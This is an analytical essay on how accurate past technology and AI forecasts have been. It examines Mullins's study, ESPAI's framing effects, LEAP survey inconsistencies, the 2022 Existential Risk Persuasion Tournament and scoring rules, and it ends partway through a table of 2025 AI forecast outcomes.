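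The 2018 study didn't always use the panels' own answers. Gordon and Helmer also wrote short sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, and some of the forecasts that Mullins's team assessed match those sketches. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, gives one of these forecasts, that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, as an example of an imprecise forecast. He asks whether a machine that could only do IQ tests would count. The automation panel had answered a much clearer question, about a machine that could respond to standard IQ tests printed in English and score above 150. The panel's median date for this was 1990.

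In another sketch, soldiers had a "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Mullins's team noted that the bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fitted that description, and suspected they were misreading the forecast. They probably were misreading it, because the weapons panel's fuller description mentions silent plastic projectiles lit with a match.

The sketches also distort the dates. The science panel's median for effective and inexpensive fertility control was 1970, and in the sketch of 1984 people are practising it. A researcher who takes 1984 as the predicted year would count an arrival in 1970, the panel's median, as a 14-year error and a failure.

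For other forecasts, the team seems to have used the middle half of the panellists' answers as the predicted period. "Reliable weather forecasts", for example, became a forecast for 1972 to 1988. But this range shows how much the panellists disagreed about the year by which the event was 50% likely to have happened, and their median was 1975. Mullins measured temporal error from the middle of the range, here 1980. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the median usually fell about a third of the way through the range, so the middle will usually be later than the panel's best guess. For a median of 2000, the typical range was 1988 to 2024, with its middle at 2006. Mullins found that events forecast by experts happened on average about six years earlier than predicted. Some of that error probably comes from how the team coded the forecasts.

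The share of predicted events that happened is more reliable, because changing a predicted year makes no difference to the 39 events that had not happened. Misreadings like the bazooka one would, if anything, make the experts look better at predicting whether something would happen, because old inventions are counted as correct predictions.

But this is only one study, and many of its errors were probably connected. The sketch of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. One wrong assumption about space budgets could have made all of these forecasts wrong. The 2018 data are good evidence that Gordon and Helmer's panels expected too much, but they can't show that experts in general are worse at predicting whether something will happen than when.

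### Did the experts beat guessing?

Four of the five methods in Mullins's table clearly beat an uninformed guess, which succeeded 21% of the time. The experts succeeded only 17% of the time, yet Mullins concluded that they also predicted better than the guess. Mullins had tested the hypothesis that each method was at least as good as guessing, which would be rejected only if the method's success rate was improbably low. The experts' rate wasn't low enough to reject it (p = 0.30), and Mullins read this as evidence that they were better than guessing, but the result doesn't show that. It means only that the test didn't establish that they were worse.

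An appendix to the study gives p = 0.04 for the experts when the outliers are included, which would mean the experts did significantly worse than guessing. That number looks like a mistake, because it fits a guessing rate of about 25%, while the stated rate of 21% would give a p-value of about 0.15.

The comparison also favoured the random guess. Mullins modelled it as a random year up to 36 years ahead, for an event equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. Every event in this model therefore happens, while two thirds of the events the experts forecast didn't. Among those that did, the experts' dates fell within the window 53% of the time, far above the random guess's 21%. This rough comparison suggests that the experts had some skill at predicting when events would happen, and that their low overall score comes mainly from events that never happened. Muehlhauser finds the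 random-guess baselines in both the 2013 and the 2018 study unconvincing.

### Right direction, wrong date

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts graded the innovations on a scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% got an average grade of "Okay" or better. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

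"Not Yet" describes a mistake about when, and "Oops" is closer to a mistake about whether. Averaging the grades hides the difference. If half the judges say "Okay" and half say "Oops", the average is the same as if they all say "Not Yet".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000. He finds support in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave those even odds, "give or take a factor of five", or between 17% and 83%, so they should have given anything on the main list a chance above 83%. If he is right, they were badly overconfident about a whether question with a deadline. However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future.

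About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper.

Kott and Perconti found a similar split in forecasts of military technology. They collected 81 statements about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use by 2020. The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that mainly gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles.

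Kott and Perconti also applied a looser standard. They counted a forecast as pointing in the right direction if its field had advanced significantly and was still attracting research money. At least 72 of the 81 statements (89%) met this standard.

The 0.76 is based on whether systems had arrived by 2020, with the same credit for one that arrived in 1999 as for one that arrived in 2019, so it isn't quite a score for when. The 89% isn't quite a score for whether, because a forecast could count as correct without the technology ever arriving. Gordon and Helmer's science panel expected controlled thermonuclear power by 1986. Nobody had built a fusion power station even by 2000, but the forecast would easily pass this looser test because governments have kept funding the research. A forecast in the right direction may be useful to a research manager, as Kott and Perconti argue, but it is a much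 weaker prediction than one that the technology will exist.

Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that some line of research made enough progress, they changed this to a flat statement that it would be available. When the research fell short, the original conditional forecast would have been void, but the edited version counts as wrong. The 0.76 may therefore understate how well the forecasters did.

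### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser studied records like these and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they assessed. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the team found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

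Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they were overconfident. Someone who was right half the time would be well calibrated if they had claimed 50% confidence, but far too confident if they had claimed 90%. Many also had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check their forecasts.

Muehlhauser's objection about causes is the most damaging to the 2013 claim. To learn whether experts or trend lines are better at a given kind of forecast, researchers would need to test both on the same questions, ideally in an experiment. In the 2018 data, nearly every document used a single method, so a difference between methods could just as well come from differences in subject, author or decade. He also doubts that much can be learned from old exercises about today's forecasters, who may have had calibration training and may be answering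 different kinds of questions.

### The missing "no" forecasts

People mostly publish forecasts of things they expect to happen. So a list of predicted inventions shows how often those predictions came true, but not how often the same people wrongly dismissed something.

Suppose 40 of 100 possible inventions will eventually arrive. A cautious forecaster publishes ten predictions, of which nine come true, and a bold one publishes 60, of which 36 come true. The cautious forecaster has the higher realised share, 90% against 60%. But if leaving an invention out counts as predicting that it won't arrive, the cautious forecaster wrongly dismisses 31 inventions and the bold one only four. On that basis, the bold forecaster is right about 72 of the 100 inventions and the cautious one about 68, so the realised share ranks them in the wrong order.

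Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel suggested 58 ideas, and the researchers dropped 26 of them because most panellists thought they were infeasible, ineffective or both. The judgements of infeasibility would have been useful "no" forecasts. The report did include some forecasts of this kind. For example, the median answer for a military force on the Moon was "never", which has been right so far.

Under Mullins's rules, a forecast of 40% or less counted as a prediction that the event would not occur, but the dataset contained no negative forecasts. The study also excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen, and so left out much of the doubt that forecasters had expressed.

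Only four or five of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements are negative, depending on whether you count the prediction that tanks would get no lighter. All came from one author, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two of the other sources predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. The records contain very few such disagreements about whether a technology would be available. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of missed technologies a profound limitation of their study and of the field. They consider a missed technology as serious an error as a false prediction, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may be surprised by an enemy who has it.

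Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the questions themselves, before anyone knows the answers. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts come closest to what is needed. Tetlock asked, for instance, whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within ten or 25 years. The experts had to answer whether or not they expected it to happen. But when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their deadlines.

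One small technology-related study did include equal numbers of yes and no predictions. In 1981, its participants predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur and that the other nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right thirty years later. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

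## Why do answers change when people are asked for a year instead of a probability?

Researchers who write their own questions can collect "no" forecasts as well as "yes" ones, but the answers depend on the wording. One question might ask for the chance that an event happens within 20 years, and another for the number of years until there is a 50% chance that it has happened. The answers should be consistent because both describe the same probability distribution over when the event happens, but in surveys about AI the two questions have produced dates as much as two decades apart.

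### A randomised test

ESPAI gives the best evidence because it assigns the wording at random. In 2023 each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time for each milestone they saw. The fixed-probability half estimated the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The fixed-year half estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years (or 10, 20 and 40 for the question about every task). Each respondent kept the same framing throughout. Because the two groups were large and random, they should hold similar beliefs, so a big difference between their answers must come from the wording.

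*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a large difference between the two groups. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probability group and 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-year group.

The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates show the same thing before any curve-fitting. These are the medians:

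| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 5, 20 and 50 | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| Machines can do every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

The fixed-probability group thought it would take 20 years for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, while the fixed-year group put the chance at only 30% in the same period. The gap also appears in narrower questions, such as when machines could replace retail salespeople. The fixed-year group's median chance of this by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the fixed-probability group gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

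AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the last time with 1,580 researchers (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Grace's *FAQ* describes the editions as very similar. Fixed-year questions had already given later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, who answered similar questions while the 2016 survey was in preparation, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing much about AI.

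The framing gap makes any single forecast year from the survey doubtful, but it affects comparisons between editions less, as long as each edition uses both framings in the same way. The combined forecast for every task was 37 years in 2022. In 2023, even the fixed-year group gave a forecast of 34 years, so researchers really had moved their forecasts closer.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations). The occupation date was also more than 60 years later than the task date in the 2016 edition and in the 2022 edition, where the years were 2060 and 2164.

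It is also hard to reconcile with the definitions. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every task in every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come at about the same time or earlier, but the respondents put it much later.

Sarma and colleagues call this a framing effect, but they describe the earlier milestone as AI that can do *most* professions as well as a typical human. Under that definition, the two questions would be about clearly different events, and a gap between the answers would be reasonable. The gap is so odd because ESPAI actually defines the milestone as covering *every* task.

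Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that only the task question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. This is a poor explanation for most of the gap. In the raw answers from the fixed-year group, the median chance of automation within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to think a major disruption about 93% likely, even if they assumed it would make automation impossible.

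People may also have read the occupation question as requiring employers to adopt the machines, though the survey told them to think only about feasibility. They may have thought more about physical work when picturing jobs than when picturing tasks.

The order of the questions may also matter. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for four of them (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general. But ESPAI didn't randomise this part of the design, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the word "occupation".

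### How thousands of answers become one year

The year 2047 is the product of several choices, not an answer that anyone in the survey gave. Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis to see which of those choices matter.

The analysts first fit a curve to each person's three points, because one group gave years and the other gave probabilities, and the two kinds of answer can't simply be averaged together. ESPAI's analysts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with only two adjustable numbers, so the curves generally can't pass through all three points. Some fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

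The next choice is how to combine people's answers. The published analysis averages the probabilities for each year, giving the two framings equal weight. The result for tasks is 2047, between 2040 for the group given one framing and 2057 for the group given the other. If AI Impacts had used only one framing, the survey's most quoted number would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, even though everyone's beliefs were the same. For comparison, the much-discussed shift between the 2022 and 2023 editions was 13 years.

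Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. This makes a large difference when people disagree strongly. Suppose three of five experts are certain that a technology will arrive by 2050 and two are certain that it never will. The average probability stays at 60% from 2050 onwards, so the average curve never reaches 80%. The median is 100% over the same period, though neither number describes the panel well.

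The last choice is which question to report. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two headline years. Six reported only the year for tasks, one reported both, and none reported only the later year for occupations. Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two questions as versions of one question and pool the answers, with equal weight on each:

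| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun gives 2110 for occupations, where the original paper has 2116.) The pooled curve reaches 80% earlier than either of the curves that went into it because it uses medians and they use averages. A minority of firm sceptics can keep an average below 80% for centuries, but they have much less effect on a median.

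The 2073 estimate is no more reliable than the 2047 one. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling answers about tasks with answers about occupations. If respondents took the two questions to be about different events, the pooled year doesn't forecast either event. Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on the curve and show how much people disagree is easier to accept. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

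### A survey in which the gap nearly vanished

The framing effect isn't always so clear. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues also used both framings to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

Among the researchers, the fixed-year medians were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The fixed-probability medians were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the fixed-probability medians gives about 18% for 2034. The fixed-year group therefore gave a higher probability for 2034, but a lower one for 2100, at 70% against 90%.

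Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, compared the 50% dates under the two framings, and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). With about 1,400 respondents, a gap as large as ESPAI's should have been easy to see unless the curve fitting removed it. But people disagree enormously about this subject, which makes any gap harder to detect.

The survey also asked for the chance that AI systems would *never* have subjective experience. The median was 10% for researchers and 25% for the public. At least half of the public sample thought the chance of "never" was 25% or more, so their probability of it happening by any given year can't exceed 75%. Yet the fixed-probability question required a year by which the chance would reach 90%, so many of these people had no correct answer to give. The public's median answer was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing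 "never" option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts too early.

### Testing the explanations

The missing option suggests a simple explanation for the ESPAI gap. People who are asked for a year may assume that the event will happen and say when, while people who are asked for a probability allow for the chance that it won't. The fixed-probability answers (years) would then be conditional forecasts, and the fixed-year answers (probabilities) would be unconditional ones.

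This works surprisingly well for the question about every task. If there is a 35% chance that machines will never manage it, we can read the fixed-probability medians as conditional forecasts and multiply their probabilities by 0.65. This gives 15% within 10 years, 33% within 20 and 50% within 40. The fixed-year group said 10%, 30% and 50%.

But the same account does not explain the gap for retail salespeople. The median fixed-year respondent gave a 90% chance within 50 years, and more than a quarter gave 100%, so few of them can have thought "never" at all likely. The gap still appeared, with most fixed-probability respondents reaching 90% far sooner than 50 years. An unspoken "if it happens" may widen the gap for contested events, but the gap must also have another cause.

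Anchoring is another possible explanation. People's estimates tend to drift towards numbers they have just seen, and a respondent who sees "10, 20 and 50 years" might take the middle period as a hint about when the event is likely. This could explain the result for retail salespeople, where the fixed-year group's median was exactly 50% at 20 years. It doesn't explain the result for every occupation. In another case, the fixed-probability group gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, so a hint of 20 years should have made the fixed-year group's forecasts earlier. Instead they were later, reaching 10% at 50 years rather than 40. Median answers for the 50-year period were also as different as 10% and 90%, so respondents were not just spreading their probability over the years on offer.

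People may also be insensitive to the length of the period, so that their probabilities rise too little between a 10-year question and a 50-year one. Fixed-year curves would then be too flat, starting too high and ending too low. In the survey on subjective experience, the fixed-year curve does start above the fixed-probability curve and end below it. In ESPAI's task question, the fixed-year curve is also flatter, but it is already lower at ten years, at 10% against about 23% on a line through the other group's answers. We also can't tell from the difference in slope which curve is wrong, because the fixed-probability group could equally be insensitive to probability and place their 10% and 90% years too close together.

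None of these explanations fits every question. Separate experiments could test them more directly, for example by asking some people about 10, 20 and 50 years and others about 30, 60 and 150, or by adding a "never" box to the fixed-probability form for a random half of respondents.

### Eight-hour tasks

LEAP's eighth wave contains a different pair of questions whose answers should agree but apparently don't. Both concern the longest software task that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. One question was what the record would be by the end of 2026, and the other was when it would reach eight hours.

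The median expert said 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median year for eight hours was 2030. The table compares the groups, using answers published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Group | Median record at end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Median year given for eight hours | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time needed afterwards |
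|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 | 7 months | 10–20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 | 7 months | 29–39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 | 8 months | 85–93 months |

Uncertainty about the pace can't explain the mismatch. Allowing for slow scenarios would push back the experts' average date, but not their median. Because the record never gets shorter, the chance of reaching eight hours by some date equals the chance that the record on that date is at least eight hours. Anyone whose answers are consistent will therefore give, as their median year, the year in which their median record reaches eight hours. If that year is 2030, they must expect progress to slow down.

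ESPAI's framing effect can't explain it either, because asking for a year in ESPAI produced earlier dates than asking for a probability, whereas the LEAP question that asked for a year produced the more distant forecast. The first LEAP question gives a date and asks for a quantity, so it isn't a fixed-year question in ESPAI's sense, and people may well answer it differently from either ESPAI framing. They could start from the current record and adjust upwards a little, which would explain why all three groups gave answers between 3 and 4 hours. For the second question, they might rely on a general feeling about how far off such a capable AI is, and the groups differ by nine years on that.

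A modest slowdown would explain the superforecasters' answers, since it would move their date from late 2027 into 2028. The public's answers are hard to believe as a considered view, because the record would have to double in eight months and then take more than seven years to double again. The experts fall in between. Some may sincerely expect progress to become four or five times slower, and they may have good reasons. But the slowdown would have to begin almost exactly where the first question stops, so it seems more likely that they didn't compare their two answers. Probably both an expected slowdown and a failure to compare answers contribute, and a third question, about the record at the end of 2028, would show how much each does.

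The near-term answers were probably worse. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had almost reached the experts' figure for December with more than seven months to go.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

LEAP's first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of that scenario.

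Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal worked through the consequences and distinguished three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick it, and what share of the panel will pick it.

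One person with one set of beliefs can give very different answers, as an example close to titotal's shows. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The chance that most of the panel picks "rapid" is then 23%, but the expected share of the panel picking it is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The best answer for the share is 36% if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's does, but it would be 20% if the rule penalised absolute errors.

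Nobody knows which question each person had in mind when answering, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

The Institute chose its wording because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote by the panel gives a result that can be scored. A co-author of the report at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgement is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. By early December 2025 the Institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several questions, and titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. titotal proposes asking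 for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel that can be scored.

Bouchard also complained about anchoring. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less than this had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and might conclude that the survey's designers considered the other two scenarios normal. The report's author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had *already* happened, which suggests that not everyone found the scale too ambitious. LEAP used only one version of the question, so neither side can show whether the scenarios changed the answers. Testing that would require giving random halves of the panel different scenarios, as in ESPAI.

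Bouchard's strongest example of a wording effect comes from a 2023 survey by the same Institute. When the Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "one in X" and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The report's author considers this a special problem of measuring very small probabilities. That is probably right, and effects this large are unlikely on questions about when AI will do a surgeon's job. But percentages for catastrophes call for caution, since a respondent who thinks "very unlikely" may type 5% or 1% simply because those small numbers come to mind.

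### Which framing is more accurate?

Nobody knows yet, as AI Impacts said of the 2016 results and Grace and colleagues said of the 2023 results. Grace and colleagues therefore gave the framings equal weight, which is sensible when the cause is unknown but isn't evidence that the truth lies midway between the two answers.

ESPAI could eventually test which question format gives more accurate forecasts better than most surveys could, because random halves of one group of experts forecast the same events at the same time. Analysts could take probabilities from both groups' curves at the same deadlines and compare Brier scores. They would have to include the milestones that AI missed, because counting only those it has already reached would tend to favor the fixed-probability group just for giving earlier dates.

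Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because the milestones are not independent. A few years of unusually fast progress would bring many of them forward together, making the framing that gives earlier dates look better on nearly every question. If progress stalled, the framing that gives later dates would look better. Dozens of milestones could therefore amount to little more than one observation about the speed of AI progress. A convincing test would need to try both framings on many unrelated subjects, including some where events usually come later than people expect.

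## How have whether and when forecasts about AI turned out?

AI has already reached at least one of ESPAI's milestones, nearly three decades before the median forecast, and LEAP had asked about almost the same event in a different form. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of the seven, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10%, 20% and 60%.

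The solution came a year later, on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof, found by one of the company's internal AI systems, that the equations for fluid flow can produce a singularity in finite time, or "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

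### One belief, several scores

The forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. LEAP didn't ask for a date, but its median answers of 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 imply one. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it passes 50% in the middle of 2038, nearly 12 years after the event. Yet the 60% answer for 2040 earns a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

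The table gives scores for these answers on the mathematics alone, counting the event as having happened in 2026. It also includes a hypothetical forecaster who has the same median as ESPAI, 2054, and assumes a constant hazard of about 2.3% a year.

| Deadline (end of) | LEAP's median expert | Brier score | Invented forecaster with a 2054 median | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 7% | 0.87 |
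| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 31% | 0.48 |
| 2100 | (not asked) | | 83% | 0.03 |

The invented forecaster misses the date by 28 years and still gets an almost perfect score for "by 2100". When the deadline is distant, nearly any error in timing has little effect on the score. But anyone whose median date is later than 2040 gives "by 2040" at most a 50% chance, so they can't score better than 0.25 on that question if the event happens by then.

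The median expert's CRPS is about 7.3 for the yearly deadlines from 2026 to 2040, if LEAP's three answers are joined by straight lines. The curve that scored a respectable 0.16 therefore did worse overall than answering 50% for every year, which would have scored 3.75.

The experts also disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave one below 30%. On that question, the first group scores 0.04 or better and the second scores 0.49 or worse.

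The gap between 2038 and 2054 can't be attributed to asking for probabilities instead of years. LEAP's survey came at least eight months later, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also had different respondents and counted substantial help as well as a full solution.

Metaculus asked both kinds of question as well. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast was December 2033 when 14 people had answered. When 17 had answered, it was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Both samples are tiny. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025 and drew 73 forecasters,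 who put the chance at 1%. It didn't happen by then, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001. That nearly perfect forecast gave no indication that the event would happen 14 months after the deadline.

### What counts as solved

These scores depend on treating the problem as solved when the proof appeared. But according to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's question resolves yes only if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. Otherwise it resolves no.

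Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, looked up the Clay Institute's rules for considering a problem solved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

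If the Clay Institute reports nothing until its conditions are met, the 2027 question will resolve no, even though AI solved the problem 15 months before the deadline. Mayland's 2% will then score 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% will score 0.01. On the mathematics alone they score 0.96 and 0.81. The 2030 question could go either way. The median expert's 20% scores 0.64 if the Institute acts in time, but 0.04 if it takes seven years, as it did with the one problem solved earlier. (LEAP's wording asks for a report that someone has found a solution, which could come well before a prize.)

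So a low answer for 2027 is hard to interpret. The panelist may have doubted AI's ability, or may have been taking the two-year rule into account. LEAP's summary of the written reasons shows that many panelists who gave low answers cited the rule.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a broader test of forecasts than a single event does. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and its companion post report that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

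Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI then achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
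| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question was originally a when question, about the year in which AI would win gold. Superforecasters put nearly all their probability on years after 2025. Scored as a whether question with a deadline of July 2025, their 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. But a forecaster who gave a 2.3% chance by 2025 could have had a median of 2030 or 2070. The 2030 forecast would have been only slightly late, yet both would get the same Brier score for 2025.

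The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. This is some reason to doubt that the AI specialists did better because they knew more, although the climate specialists were different people.

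Across all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse. Individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

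The Institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views about long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview, reports that specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. The 2025 results give no reason to move towards either estimate. Many of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and accuracy on topics such as the price of hydrogen is probably a poor guide to how well someone can judge the risk of human extinction from AI.

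### One year ahead

Forecasters did better when the horizon was short and they already expected fast progress. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI developments in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the answers.

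| Measure at the end of 2025 | Latest value available to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
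| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

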